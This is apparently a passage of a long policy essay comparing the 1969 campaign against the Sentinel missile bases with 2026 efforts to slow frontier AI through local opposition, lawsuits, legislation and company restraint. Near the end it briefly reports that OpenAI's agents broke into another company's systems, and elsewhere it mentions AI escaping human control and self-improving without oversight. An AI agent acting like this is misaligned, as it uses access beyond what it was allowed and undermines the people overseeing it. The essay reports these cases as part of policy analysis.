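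During the briefing the Argonne scientists quietly passed around a leaflet with a map of the sixty square miles that one warhead would flatten and burn. When someone invited Starbird and Foster to debate the scientists, they said they had to leave for Washington at once. The scientists then had the remaining townspeople and reporters to themselves.

The Army responded by sending three officers and a civilian public-relations man on tour with a slide presentation, but gave up after about a month. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, the more people heard, the more they organized, and one village board after another voted against the site.

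The opposition was probably less uniform than that. Robert McClory, the Republican who represented Libertyville, told the January hearing that no local government had complained to him. He later corrected himself, because Highland Park's city council had passed a resolution two days before he testified, and he believed the village of Lincolnshire had done something similar. He also said that many constituents who spoke to him in person supported the base or didn't mind it. Roman Pucinski, a Chicago Democrat whose district the base would protect but not contain, supported the site and said the mayors of Libertyville and Zion did too.

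### Did Chicago need a missile in its suburbs?

The Argonne scientists had argued that the Spartan missile, with its 400-mile range, did not need to be near Chicago to protect the city. On January 13, 1969, Representative Sidney Yates of Chicago asked Colonel Robert Marshall, an Army expert on Sentinel, about Bong, a disused air base in southern Wisconsin. Marshall conceded that a Spartan based there would protect Chicago against a primitive Chinese attack as well as a Spartan at Libertyville would.

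At the hearing two days later, Yates said Bong was 125 miles north, while Pucinski put it about 50 miles from Chicago. Starbird gave more precise figures, placing it about 35 miles north of Libertyville and 40 nautical miles north of the heavily developed area, which was about 32 nautical miles deep. In ordinary miles, the nearest heavily developed part of Chicago was about 46 miles from Bong and the farthest about 83. Spartan could reach several times farther than that, and would have had plenty of range even if Yates had been right.

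Sprint, by contrast, had a range of perhaps 30 miles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Missiles Near Cities?* (1968). The estimate came from the federation's Chicago chapter, whose president worked at Argonne. A Sprint at Bong couldn't have protected any of Chicago. One at Libertyville might have covered the northern part, but the Army had no plans to put Sprints there.

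Starbird answered that China might learn to use decoys. The defenders could then pick out the warhead only when it was close to its target, and an interceptor launched from far away would arrive too late. He said that against such a severe attack, a base at Bong would protect only a fraction of the people that one at Libertyville would. He also claimed that Libertyville would give somewhat better protection against a simple attack, but the supporting figures were secret.

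This was a reasonable way to plan an expensive base that had to last for years, but it was politically awkward. The case for a thin defense assumed a Chinese attack without decoys, yet to explain why the base had to be in the suburbs, Starbird had to discuss the kind of attack that critics said would defeat Sentinel. Pucinski, who wanted the system, made the same point as the scientists. If the base were only ever going to hold Spartans, he said, "we ought to build this thing 200 miles away." He wanted it close so that the Army could add Sprints later.

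Residents who asked why the missiles had to be so close would soon hear that the system might grow, which led directly to the scientists' question about the arms race.

### Reading, and the effect on Congress

The Army had already started building a missile base north of Boston. One town had set aside $2,500 in 1968 to study how the base would affect it. When the Army announced a briefing in Reading for late January 1969, a citizens' committee brought more than 2,000 people and its own panel of experts.

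Patrick Friel, a former Army research official who was in the audience, wrote to Foster the next morning that people were extremely well informed and "would not accept weak answers" on the technology or the policy. He expected many of them to raise it with their representatives, and thought Congress might have to cancel the system if the rest of the country reacted the same way.

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts asked Defense Secretary Laird to stop deploying Sentinel until he had reviewed it. The top Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, also from Massachusetts, pressed its chairman, Mendel Rivers, who asked Laird what he intended to do before the work went any further. Laird halted Sentinel on February 6, eight days after the Reading meeting.

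Senators and representatives elsewhere were also hearing from constituents. Charles Percy of Illinois, an early opponent, was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week about the missiles, almost all opposed. His senior colleague Everett Dirksen, who had defended Sentinel, now wanted "a cooler and more deliberate look." Chet Holifield of California, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, also expressed doubts, and one of the proposed sites was half a mile from his house.

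The Army's process for acquiring land gave these complaints more force. The law required the Army to notify Congress before buying a site. After it sent the notices for Chicago and Seattle in December, the House Armed Services Committee asked it to buy nothing until the committee had held a hearing. Members of Congress could therefore object to each base separately, before construction made objecting pointless.

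### Why residents joined, and what moving the missiles did

Residents had to see the danger before they would object. Between 1958 and 1961 the Army had placed nuclear warheads for Nike-Hercules antiaircraft missiles in the air defenses of American cities. Starbird told the subcommittee that nobody had complained. The Army had never said which bases held the nuclear warheads, and no group of physicists had shown the neighbors a map of the blast.

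People could also oppose Sentinel without agreeing about nuclear strategy. Someone who wanted a missile defense could still want it built somewhere else. This brought in Pelly and Jackson, who would never have supported a campaign against missile defense in general, and it made the opposition look less left-wing.

It also made the opposition easier to satisfy. Pelly would have accepted the base if the Army had moved it a few miles. When Nixon moved the missiles to remote areas, the suburbs had what they wanted and the program continued. *Time* had pointed out that moving the bases would reduce the opposition but leave the cities without Sprints.

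But many residents had come to oppose more than the Libertyville site. McClory estimated that nine-tenths of his letters came from people who opposed the whole system or any missile defense. This doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the district agreed, because people who write to their congressman usually care more than their neighbors do. Some may also have opposed the system before they heard about Libertyville. Still, by January the letters were mostly about missile defense itself, as the scientists had hoped.

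*Stopping Sentinel* argues that the suburban revolt mattered more than the scientists first thought, because it made missile defense a national issue and convinced members of Congress that they should decide it for themselves. By the time the government moved the sites away from the suburbs, senators were paying attention, and the scientists had another argument ready about whether Safeguard would work. Without that argument, the campaign might well have ended when the sites moved.

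### Was it right to frighten people about an accident?

Inglis said the scientists had used the possibility of an accidental explosion to "wake people up." Most of them thought the arms race was much more dangerous. Some felt disillusioned when the public, which had said little about nuclear weapons for almost 25 years, objected only once the weapons were coming to the suburbs.

They argued that Sentinel's warheads would be harder to keep safe than other nuclear weapons. A bomber crew had minutes or hours to arm a bomb, but a Sentinel warhead had to be ready within seconds or, at most, a few minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' Chicago chapter reasoned in its 1968 statement that less time meant a smaller safety margin. It also cited reports that three of the four safety devices on a warhead had triggered when an American nuclear weapon accidentally fell on Spain. If a Spartan exploded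 in its silo, fallout might kill millions of people in and around Chicago.

Experts disagreed about the risk of an accidental explosion. Bethe, the system's most prominent critic, told reporters that he was not worried about its safety. A Pentagon official told *Time* that someone would have to climb into the silo, rewire the warhead and bring in extra power to set it off. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. Pucinski accused the Argonne scientists of a double standard, since they had often assured the laboratory's neighbors that nuclear work there was safe.

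That accusation wasn't quite fair, because a reactor accident can't produce the explosion of a hydrogen bomb. A better objection is that the leaflet's map showed exactly what an explosion would destroy, while nobody could say how likely one was, and people tend to remember a map better than the word "remote." But the scientists usually did say the risk was remote. Calvin Trillin of *The New Yorker* heard them tell audiences that an explosion was extremely unlikely before they described the deaths.

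In the scientists' defense, *Stopping Sentinel* says they thought no benefit from the base justified even a small chance of a great catastrophe. They also guessed that an accident might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago. Their strongest defense is that the people who would bear the risk had no part in the decision, and Starbird had told them the risk didn't exist. The scientists chose to emphasize a lesser worry, but they believed what they said about it and gave people the means to check it.

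AI researchers who want to work with opponents of data centers face a harder version of this problem. Campaigns against data centers tend to focus on their water use. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a March 2026 newsletter article, reports that some AI safety advocates think the water problem is greatly exaggerated, and its writer agrees with them. A researcher who repeated a claim about water that he believed was wrong would be acting worse than Inglis did, and would make his warnings about AI easier to discredit. He could still support a town's complaint about noise or electricity if he had checked that it was true.

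### What residents dislike about data centers

Data centers are the part of the AI industry most likely to be built near people's homes. An NBC survey cited by Understanding AI found that 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% had a negative one. According to Common Dreams (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on December 2 that most Americans oppose building AI data centers in their communities. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has placed a moratorium on building them in the state.

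Pelly's constituents on Bainbridge Island worried about water for cooling and about expensive land. Neighbors of data centers have similar worries, and they also worry about noise and power bills. Prominent politicians in both parties are skeptical of AI, too. Understanding AI lists Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, as potential allies, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has put lost jobs first on his list of risks.

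But a data center isn't dangerous in the way a missile base was. A family in Libertyville would have lived beside a warhead that might explode. If AI systems escape human control, people living near a data center will be no worse off than anyone else. An AI researcher could hand out a map of a data center's noise or power lines, but the danger from uncontrolled AI has no equivalent of the sixty square miles.

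Data center builders also depend much less on any one location than the Army did. Sentinel was supposed to cover the whole country with about 15 bases, so a missing base would have left a gap in the defense. The Army could move the Seattle base across the water but couldn't replace it with a second one in Texas. An AI company needs enough computing power in total, and it can train a model in one state for customers in another. If a town or state refuses a data center, the company can look elsewhere, including abroad.

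Enough refusals could still slow the industry by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but the companies would decide how to use what they had. According to estimates Daniel Kokotajlo cited to the Senate, OpenAI and Anthropic already use about half of their computing power for AI research. A company short of computing power might cut back on serving customers and keep the research going, particularly if it believed that automating research would put it ahead of its rivals. In that case, the moratorium would slow the company's customer business, which worries Kokotajlo less than its research does.

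### What would satisfy the neighbors?

Most of the local complaints have practical remedies. A company can pay for its own power supply so that other customers' bills don't rise. It can use a cooling system that needs less water, put up sound barriers, build farther from houses, or pay the town more in taxes. These remedies all cost money and some delay construction, but none changes which models the company trains or how it tests them. A town that got all of them would have few local reasons left to oppose the data center.

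The industry seems to understand this. In late September, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that AI companies and unions were forming a group to work with governments on standards and guardrails for data centers. A few days later, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI had formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with two large investors, Blackstone and SoftBank, and that the group's first job was to stop states from blocking data centers. The companies are therefore offering better terms while fighting outright bans, a sensible strategy for companies that want to keep building.

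Better terms from data center companies would benefit the neighbors, and AI researchers shouldn't expect people to refuse cheaper electricity over an argument about superintelligence. The Army erred in 1968 by offering the suburbs so little, so late, that local anger had time to turn into opposition to the whole program. A company that settles with its neighbors early may avoid that wider opposition.

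Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a way around the problem in March 2026, when they introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A quieter cooling system wouldn't end the ban, because the bill requires a law about AI. Residents who wanted to stop a data center and researchers who wanted safety rules would both have a reason to support it.

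A weakness of the bill is that construction could resume once Congress passed a law it called comprehensive, even if that law covered jobs, children and privacy but not loss of control. Safety researchers who supported the ban would have to say early what they thought the law must contain.

A town could also ask what the data center is for. Residents near Chicago learned a lot by asking why the missiles had to be so close. People at a planning meeting could ask the company how much of the site would be used to train new models, how much to run existing ones, and whether any would be used to automate AI research. The company might refuse to answer, as the Army did when someone asked how far from Chicago the base could be. But if it did answer, researchers would have something specific to discuss with the town and could explain why it mattered.

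### Have the two groups worked together?

Opponents of data centers and AI safety advocates have allied only loosely. On March 21, 2026, activists marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in U.S. history. Most of the marchers interviewed for the article feared that AI would take over and kill people, although several speakers were more concerned about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. The article gives reasons for both groups to keep their distance. Some opponents of AI consider talk of extinction industry hype, while some safety advocates don't believe the claims about data centers' water use. Local activists may also lose interest in AI's wider effects once they have stopped the data center in their neighborhood.

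Safety groups have found it easier to work with national organizations. In March the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 34 principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists signers as different as Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and several faith organizations. The article names no group that fights data centers. Some unions, however, have joined the AI companies to get data centers built.

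In November, two sets of critics targeted Anthropic within days of each other, for different reasons. On November 9, climate and community groups protested outside its Manhattan offices against its coming share sale, and police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop*, the protesters feared that soaring AI valuations could bring down the economy. Three days later, a coalition of nonprofits sued Anthropic and four other companies over safety.

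Sanders has done the most to connect these causes. In his December speech he warned about extinction and cited the polls about data centers, and he plans to reintroduce a bill to ban superintelligence in January. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may give him a better chance of a hearing. But the link still depends mainly on one politician, whereas in Chicago the physicists built it themselves by going to village meetings and answering the phone. AI researchers have so far spoken mostly to legislators, reporters and each other. They could give a town the help it needs to evaluate a company's proposal, even if the town never takes up their larger concern.

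### City bills and a lawsuit for a freeze

New York shows how far local action on AI can go and where it runs into difficulty. Dugan, who covered the City Council's October hearing for *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch," and discussing limits on AI in public schools. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, hoped the bills would become a national model.

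The whistleblower bill is probably the most useful of these to researchers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have large offices in the city and a local law could protect some of the people who work there. It's hard to see how the city could use the kill switch to stop a model that runs on computers in another state. At best it might cut off the model's use inside New York. Like a town that refuses a data center, the council can act only on the part of the company that is within its limits.

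In mid-January 1969, a group of residents opposed to the Libertyville base also sued to stop construction until judges and Congress had reviewed it. A federal judge took the case and warned the Army not to start building before he ruled. On March 3 he refused the government's request to dismiss the suit, and eleven days later Nixon announced that the missiles would be moved away from the cities. The suit didn't cause that decision, which Laird's review had already set in motion, but it added to the risk of delay at a site the Army was in a hurry to build.

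The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked for much more when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, SpaceXSI, in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They also want to stop work on AI that continually improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

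The nonprofit groups suing the AI companies rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets them argue that a business practice is unlawful because it violates other state policies. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and cite both past incidents and possible future harm.

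Nuisance is a natural complaint for someone who lives next to a missile base or a noisy data center. The nonprofits suing AI companies are trying to extend it to risks that affect the whole public, wherever people live. They also have to show that the companies have harmed them, and the harm they claim is much less vivid than a warhead at the end of the street. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

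The case does share one strength with the Argonne scientists' argument. They answered Starbird with the government's own handbook on nuclear weapons, and the nonprofits are quoting the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In a filing on November 10, two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe involving AI might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The companies will struggle to tell a judge that the danger is imaginary. They can still argue that they are managing it, and that a chief executive's forecast isn't evidence of a present nuisance.

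The judge would also have to decide what counts as "more capable" for five companies whose models are good at different things, and then check that they were complying. The judge in the Libertyville case only had to tell the Army to leave one site alone. Two narrower requests may therefore have a better chance. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. Florida's request is closer to what the Libertyville residents wanted, since it would let the work continue once someone outside the company had reviewed it.

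## Who can say no when the builder is a company?

Congress could stop the missile system by refusing to fund it, which made Congress a veto point, a body whose refusal is enough to stop or delay a project. It voted on the money every year, so opponents who lost one summer could try again the next. Nobody has the same power over a frontier AI company. Legislators, regulators, judges and investors can make some things harder or more expensive, and the companies can restrain themselves. But as of early December 2026, an American company doesn't need anyone's permission to train a more capable model.

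### Paying for missiles one year at a time

The Nixon administration kept its first request small. *Stopping Sentinel* compares the offer to an installment plan. Congress would pay for the first two sites, and the administration would ask for more only after showing that the technology worked. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told doubters that those sites would take five years to deploy, leaving plenty of time to find and fix any problems.

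The offer barely saved the program. On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. Spinardi calls this the closest the opponents came to stopping Safeguard outright. But the Senate had approved only two of the twelve planned sites, so the administration had to return for approval of the rest.

Less than six months later, in January 1970, Nixon announced plans for six more sites, although the first two were years from operating and could not have shown that the system worked. Many senators were angry that he had dropped the condition. Witnesses pointed out that nobody had answered their technical criticisms from the year before, and that China still hadn't tested a missile that could carry a warhead to the United States. Even the Senate Armed Services Committee, which usually favored new weapons, refused to approve the sites meant to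 defend against China.

In 1971 the administration asked only for the option of building a site at Washington in place of one of the four at missile fields. The committee refused this too, on the grounds that the rest of the program had slipped by almost a year and the Army wasn't ready to build more bases.

The Washington site had little support even in the White House. Against a large attack, it would have given the government a few extra minutes. Nixon's staff expected local residents to object to the missiles, and people elsewhere to object to a system that defended "politicians and generals but not ordinary people." But American negotiators had already offered the Soviets a deal in which each country would defend only its capital, and the Soviets had promptly accepted. The Senate would not pay for the Washington site, which made the offer hard to maintain and limited what the president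 could propose to Moscow.

When the two countries signed the treaty in May 1972, no American site was operating. Nixon was giving up mostly plans, which is much easier than giving up finished bases with crews and local jobs.

Many people on both sides of the ABM debate believed that a weapon was nearly impossible to stop once construction began. Adam Yarmolinsky, a critic of the system, warned in 1969 about "the momentum of the ABM production line." Spinardi found that Safeguard gathered no such momentum. In 1974 the defense secretary told Congress that the North Dakota site would run at full capacity for only a year. In November 1975 the Senate confirmed the House's vote to close the site but let the Army keep one of the radars.

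### Money that Congress doesn't vote

Spinardi explains this partly with the work of William Walker, who studied nuclear reprocessing in Britain. Large government projects survive as long as politicians and agencies stay committed to them, while the success of a commercial product depends mainly on the market. Commitments are hardest to abandon when they are written into contracts or international agreements. Safeguard had no such protection. An AI company has paying customers, and if it has also signed long contracts for electricity and computing power, it has to keep paying whether or not it trains new models.

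The amounts of money are also very different. Estimates of Sentinel's cost began at about $5 billion. In early 1969, Calvin Trillin of *The New Yorker* called it a "five- or ten-billion-dollar" shield and reported that many people expected it to grow into something ten times as expensive. Consumer prices have risen nearly tenfold since then, so $5 billion to $10 billion would be roughly $50 billion to $100 billion today.

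Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. At that rate the four companies would spend as much as the low estimate for Sentinel in about 25 days, and Congress voted on none of their plans. Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and Amazon and Microsoft matter here mostly because they rent computing power to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

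Congress pays for some government contracts with AI companies and could refuse to renew them, but the companies have other sources of money. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November share sale at $81 billion. Losing a government customer would hurt a company with that much cash, but it probably wouldn't stop the company from training models.

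### Congress would have to pass a law

To build a missile site, the administration needed both chambers of Congress to approve the money, and vetoing a defense bill would not have given Nixon money that the bill left out. Restricting an AI company requires a bill that passes both chambers and then gets either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Deadlock in Congress would therefore have hurt the missile program, but it leaves AI companies free to keep building.

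Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch." Some bills have Republican sponsors, but lawmakers haven't agreed which ideas to put in a final bill, whether federal law should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so a strong bill would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

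Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest law, a ban on superintelligence that would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares this punishment to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow legislature time to write good laws, but Congress would first have to pass the pause through the same slow process.

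The annual defense authorization bill might still help. Congress passes one nearly every year, so lawmakers who can't pass a separate AI law may be able to attach a narrower measure to it, and try again the next year if they fail. In 1969, senators fought over Safeguard in a bill of this kind. Dario Amodei has endorsed three bills about advanced chips, which Mowshowitz associates with the defense authorization bill.

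### States, the European Commission and the courts

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, showing that a state can prohibit a particular use. But the California and New York laws don't require a company to get permission before training a model.

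Mowshowitz doubts that disclosure laws alone will change much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy as its real guide. A regulator can confirm that a company has filed a document without learning much about how it makes decisions.

Congress could also take some of these powers away from the states. In 2025 some lawmakers tried to block state regulation without passing federal rules to replace it, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

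On paper, the European Commission comes closest to having a veto. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Losing that market would be expensive, but the company could still sell the model elsewhere and use it to develop the next one. The EU has also been willing to give companies more time. In July 2026 it postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

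Judges could go further by granting the freeze on new models that nonprofits requested in November, or the narrower orders that several states are seeking against OpenAI, but those cases are undecided. Courts more often influence companies by making them pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep this liability and opposes letting a company escape it merely by complying with an AI law. But liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit covers only part of the risk if an accident could do far more damage than the company is worth, and there might be nobody left to sue after a loss of control.

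### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an agreement at the White House with the leaders of six companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, though it left room for later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, and has encouraged the industry to police itself.

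The accord may still be useful, because a chief executive who has promised an outside audit will find it harder to refuse one, and a senator can ask to see the results. But an auditor can stop a model only if the company has agreed to obey, and the company can leave the accord without breaking any law.

The accord doesn't seem to have slowed Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18. The signers had agreed to controls and audits rather than a slower pace, so these releases don't mean Google broke its promise.

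### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Anthropic went further than the accord required. The six-week delay moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that training the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time."

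The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Scripps News, it is using the extra weeks to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

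Anthropic has only delayed the start of training for one model and the release of others, although some headlines said it had halted its next model. It still does research and sells its existing models. ABC News quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable." A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic can still use that help during the delay.

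Amodei wants Congress to require the 60-to-90-day wait he proposes between models, exempt safety work from it, and let a qualified agency extend it. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

An agency with those powers could say no to a company, much as Congress could in 1969. The company would have to make its case for each new model and wait until the agency was convinced. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in ways that keep competitors out. This is a good reason to be careful about who runs the agency. The Safeguard votes were partly protected against this problem because a hundred senators shared the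 power and voted in public. An agency could publish its reasons and answer to Congress, but far fewer people would watch it decide.

### How investors reacted

By the close of trading on the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares had extended their rise to 15.9%, at $106.45. Two facts make it harder to attribute the rise to Anthropic's restraint.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. Investors who had read Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, already knew about the delay five weeks before the shares jumped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on November 19 that the prospectus mentioned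 a delay of "more than a month" to protect the company's weights.

The price does show that investors didn't punish the company, at least that day. They might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers. The prospectus warned shareholders that safety measures could slow the company's progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

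Investors also have less control over Anthropic than Congress had over the Army. Congress funded the Army one year at a time and could stop. Investors who bought shares in November paid $81 billion at once. If they become worried, they can sell their shares, but the company keeps the money. A low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money and to pay employees in shares, so investors could still slow the company over time.

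They may be more useful as a check on honesty. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. But the writer believes the company did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Can a company yield faster than a government?

Johnson's administration announced Sentinel in September 1967, and work stopped almost 17 months later, after an election and suburban opposition. Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, and by October 26 Anthropic was telling investors about a delay. A company can change its plans without a vote, and it has reasons to do so that an army doesn't have.

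Researchers can influence an AI company partly because they are hard to replace. Amodei says that when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. If he is right, researchers can influence companies they have never worked for. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get hired. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set an example, which encourages the others to race.

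Public trust also matters more to a company that sells AI models to the public than it did to Bell Laboratories, which sold missiles to the Army. Frightened customers can switch to another company's model, an option taxpayers did not have with the Army in 1969.

A company can reverse a decision as quickly as it made it. The ABM Treaty bound the United States for thirty years, whereas Anthropic can end its delay as soon as it is satisfied.

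Aidinoff and Kaiser found in *We've Been Here Before* that voluntary restraint by scientists was rarely, if ever, enough. Their examples are nuclear secrecy, genetic engineering and forensic tools such as the lie detector. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he had no way to make them comply. Soviet physicists noticed that the articles had stopped appearing, took this as confirming their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take the bomb seriously.

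Genetic engineering went better, largely because people outside the field got involved. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Federal officials turned the scientists' recommendations into rules in 1976, but the rules covered only researchers with federal grants. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then set up a review board that included doctors and other residents and met in public twice a week. The board had leverage because the city might ban the work completely if members couldn't agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, which created a biohazards committee and required regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

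This is encouraging evidence that strict local rules don't have to drive an industry away. But Harvard and MIT were not going to leave Cambridge, and an AI company can move its computing to another state much more easily. The federal rules depended on government money, as the missile veto did, so neither would bind an AI company that pays for its own research.

The lie detector shows the risk of relying on a single veto. American judges mostly kept it out of criminal trials, yet by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year. Similarly, a regulator might stop a company from selling a model while the company kept using it internally.

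### Would a rival simply take over?

The strongest objection to restraint by a single company is that its competitors will carry on. Anthropic itself made this argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would change who led the field without creating the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos."

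Five months after rejecting a unilateral pause, the company delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same, so it evidently thought it could wait that long. The argument about rivals may therefore apply more to how long a company can wait than to whether it can wait at all.

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. A company that delayed would therefore lose ground mainly to other American companies, and a law that applied to all of them would prevent that.

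That law would still leave the problem of competition with China. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of the lead over China that Amodei describes, and a company would face it again with each major new model. The company would lose less than that, because it could continue its safety work and use its older models while it waited. But several long waits in a row could use up the lead, unless the United States also slowed China down, for example by restricting its access to chips.

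### The Soviet version of the argument

Supporters of missile defense made a similar argument about the Soviet Union. They said the United States had to respond because the Soviets were adding offensive missiles and already had interceptors around Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger disliked giving up any weapon unilaterally. In a secret Senate session in 1968, Richard Russell said that if humanity had to start again with another Adam and Eve, "I want them to be Americans and not Russians."

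The critics replied that a defense that decoys could defeat wasn't worth having, even if other countries had one, and that building it would make the Soviets add missiles. The Senate then held Safeguard to a few sites without waiting for an agreement, and the Soviets signed a treaty rather than take the opportunity to build a nationwide defense. Restraint on one side didn't lead to defeat in this case, though the United States gave up less than it might seem. It kept adding warheads to its own missiles, so Moscow had little to gain from a larger defense.

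AI researchers can't easily reuse the ABM critics' first reply, that the system would be useless to the country that built it, because hardly anyone who fears superintelligence believes that about AI. A lead in AI could also grow, because better models can help build their successors, while a Soviet interceptor did nothing to help design the next one.

The second reply applies better to AI companies. They do speed up because their competitors do, so restraint by one might take some pressure off the others. But the Soviets could see which missile sites Congress had refused, and American satellites could look for new Soviet radars. A company in Beijing or San Francisco can't see whether Anthropic has delayed its next training run, so it has little reason to slow down in response.

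The Senate could refuse missile sites before there was a treaty because many senators thought the sites had little value. A senator who thinks leading in AI is very valuable will want a stronger reason to accept a delay, and will ask how many months the country can spare.

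## Who holds the evidence, and what does it cost to speak?

The missile critics could make their main argument from published facts, and most of them faced few consequences for making it. Much of the evidence about advanced AI exists only inside the companies, and an employee who shares it without permission can lose his job. Some of that evidence became public in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate, but it decided what they could study, for how long, and which details they could publish.

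### Working around state secrets

Federal law made it a crime to disclose secret information about nuclear weapons, and people with security clearances had to submit relevant writing for review. Hans Bethe had seen how strict the reviewers could be in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission objected to his article on the hydrogen bomb while *Scientific American* was printing it. The magazine had to burn 3,000 copies and publish a shortened version, although its publisher insisted that the disputed material was already public.

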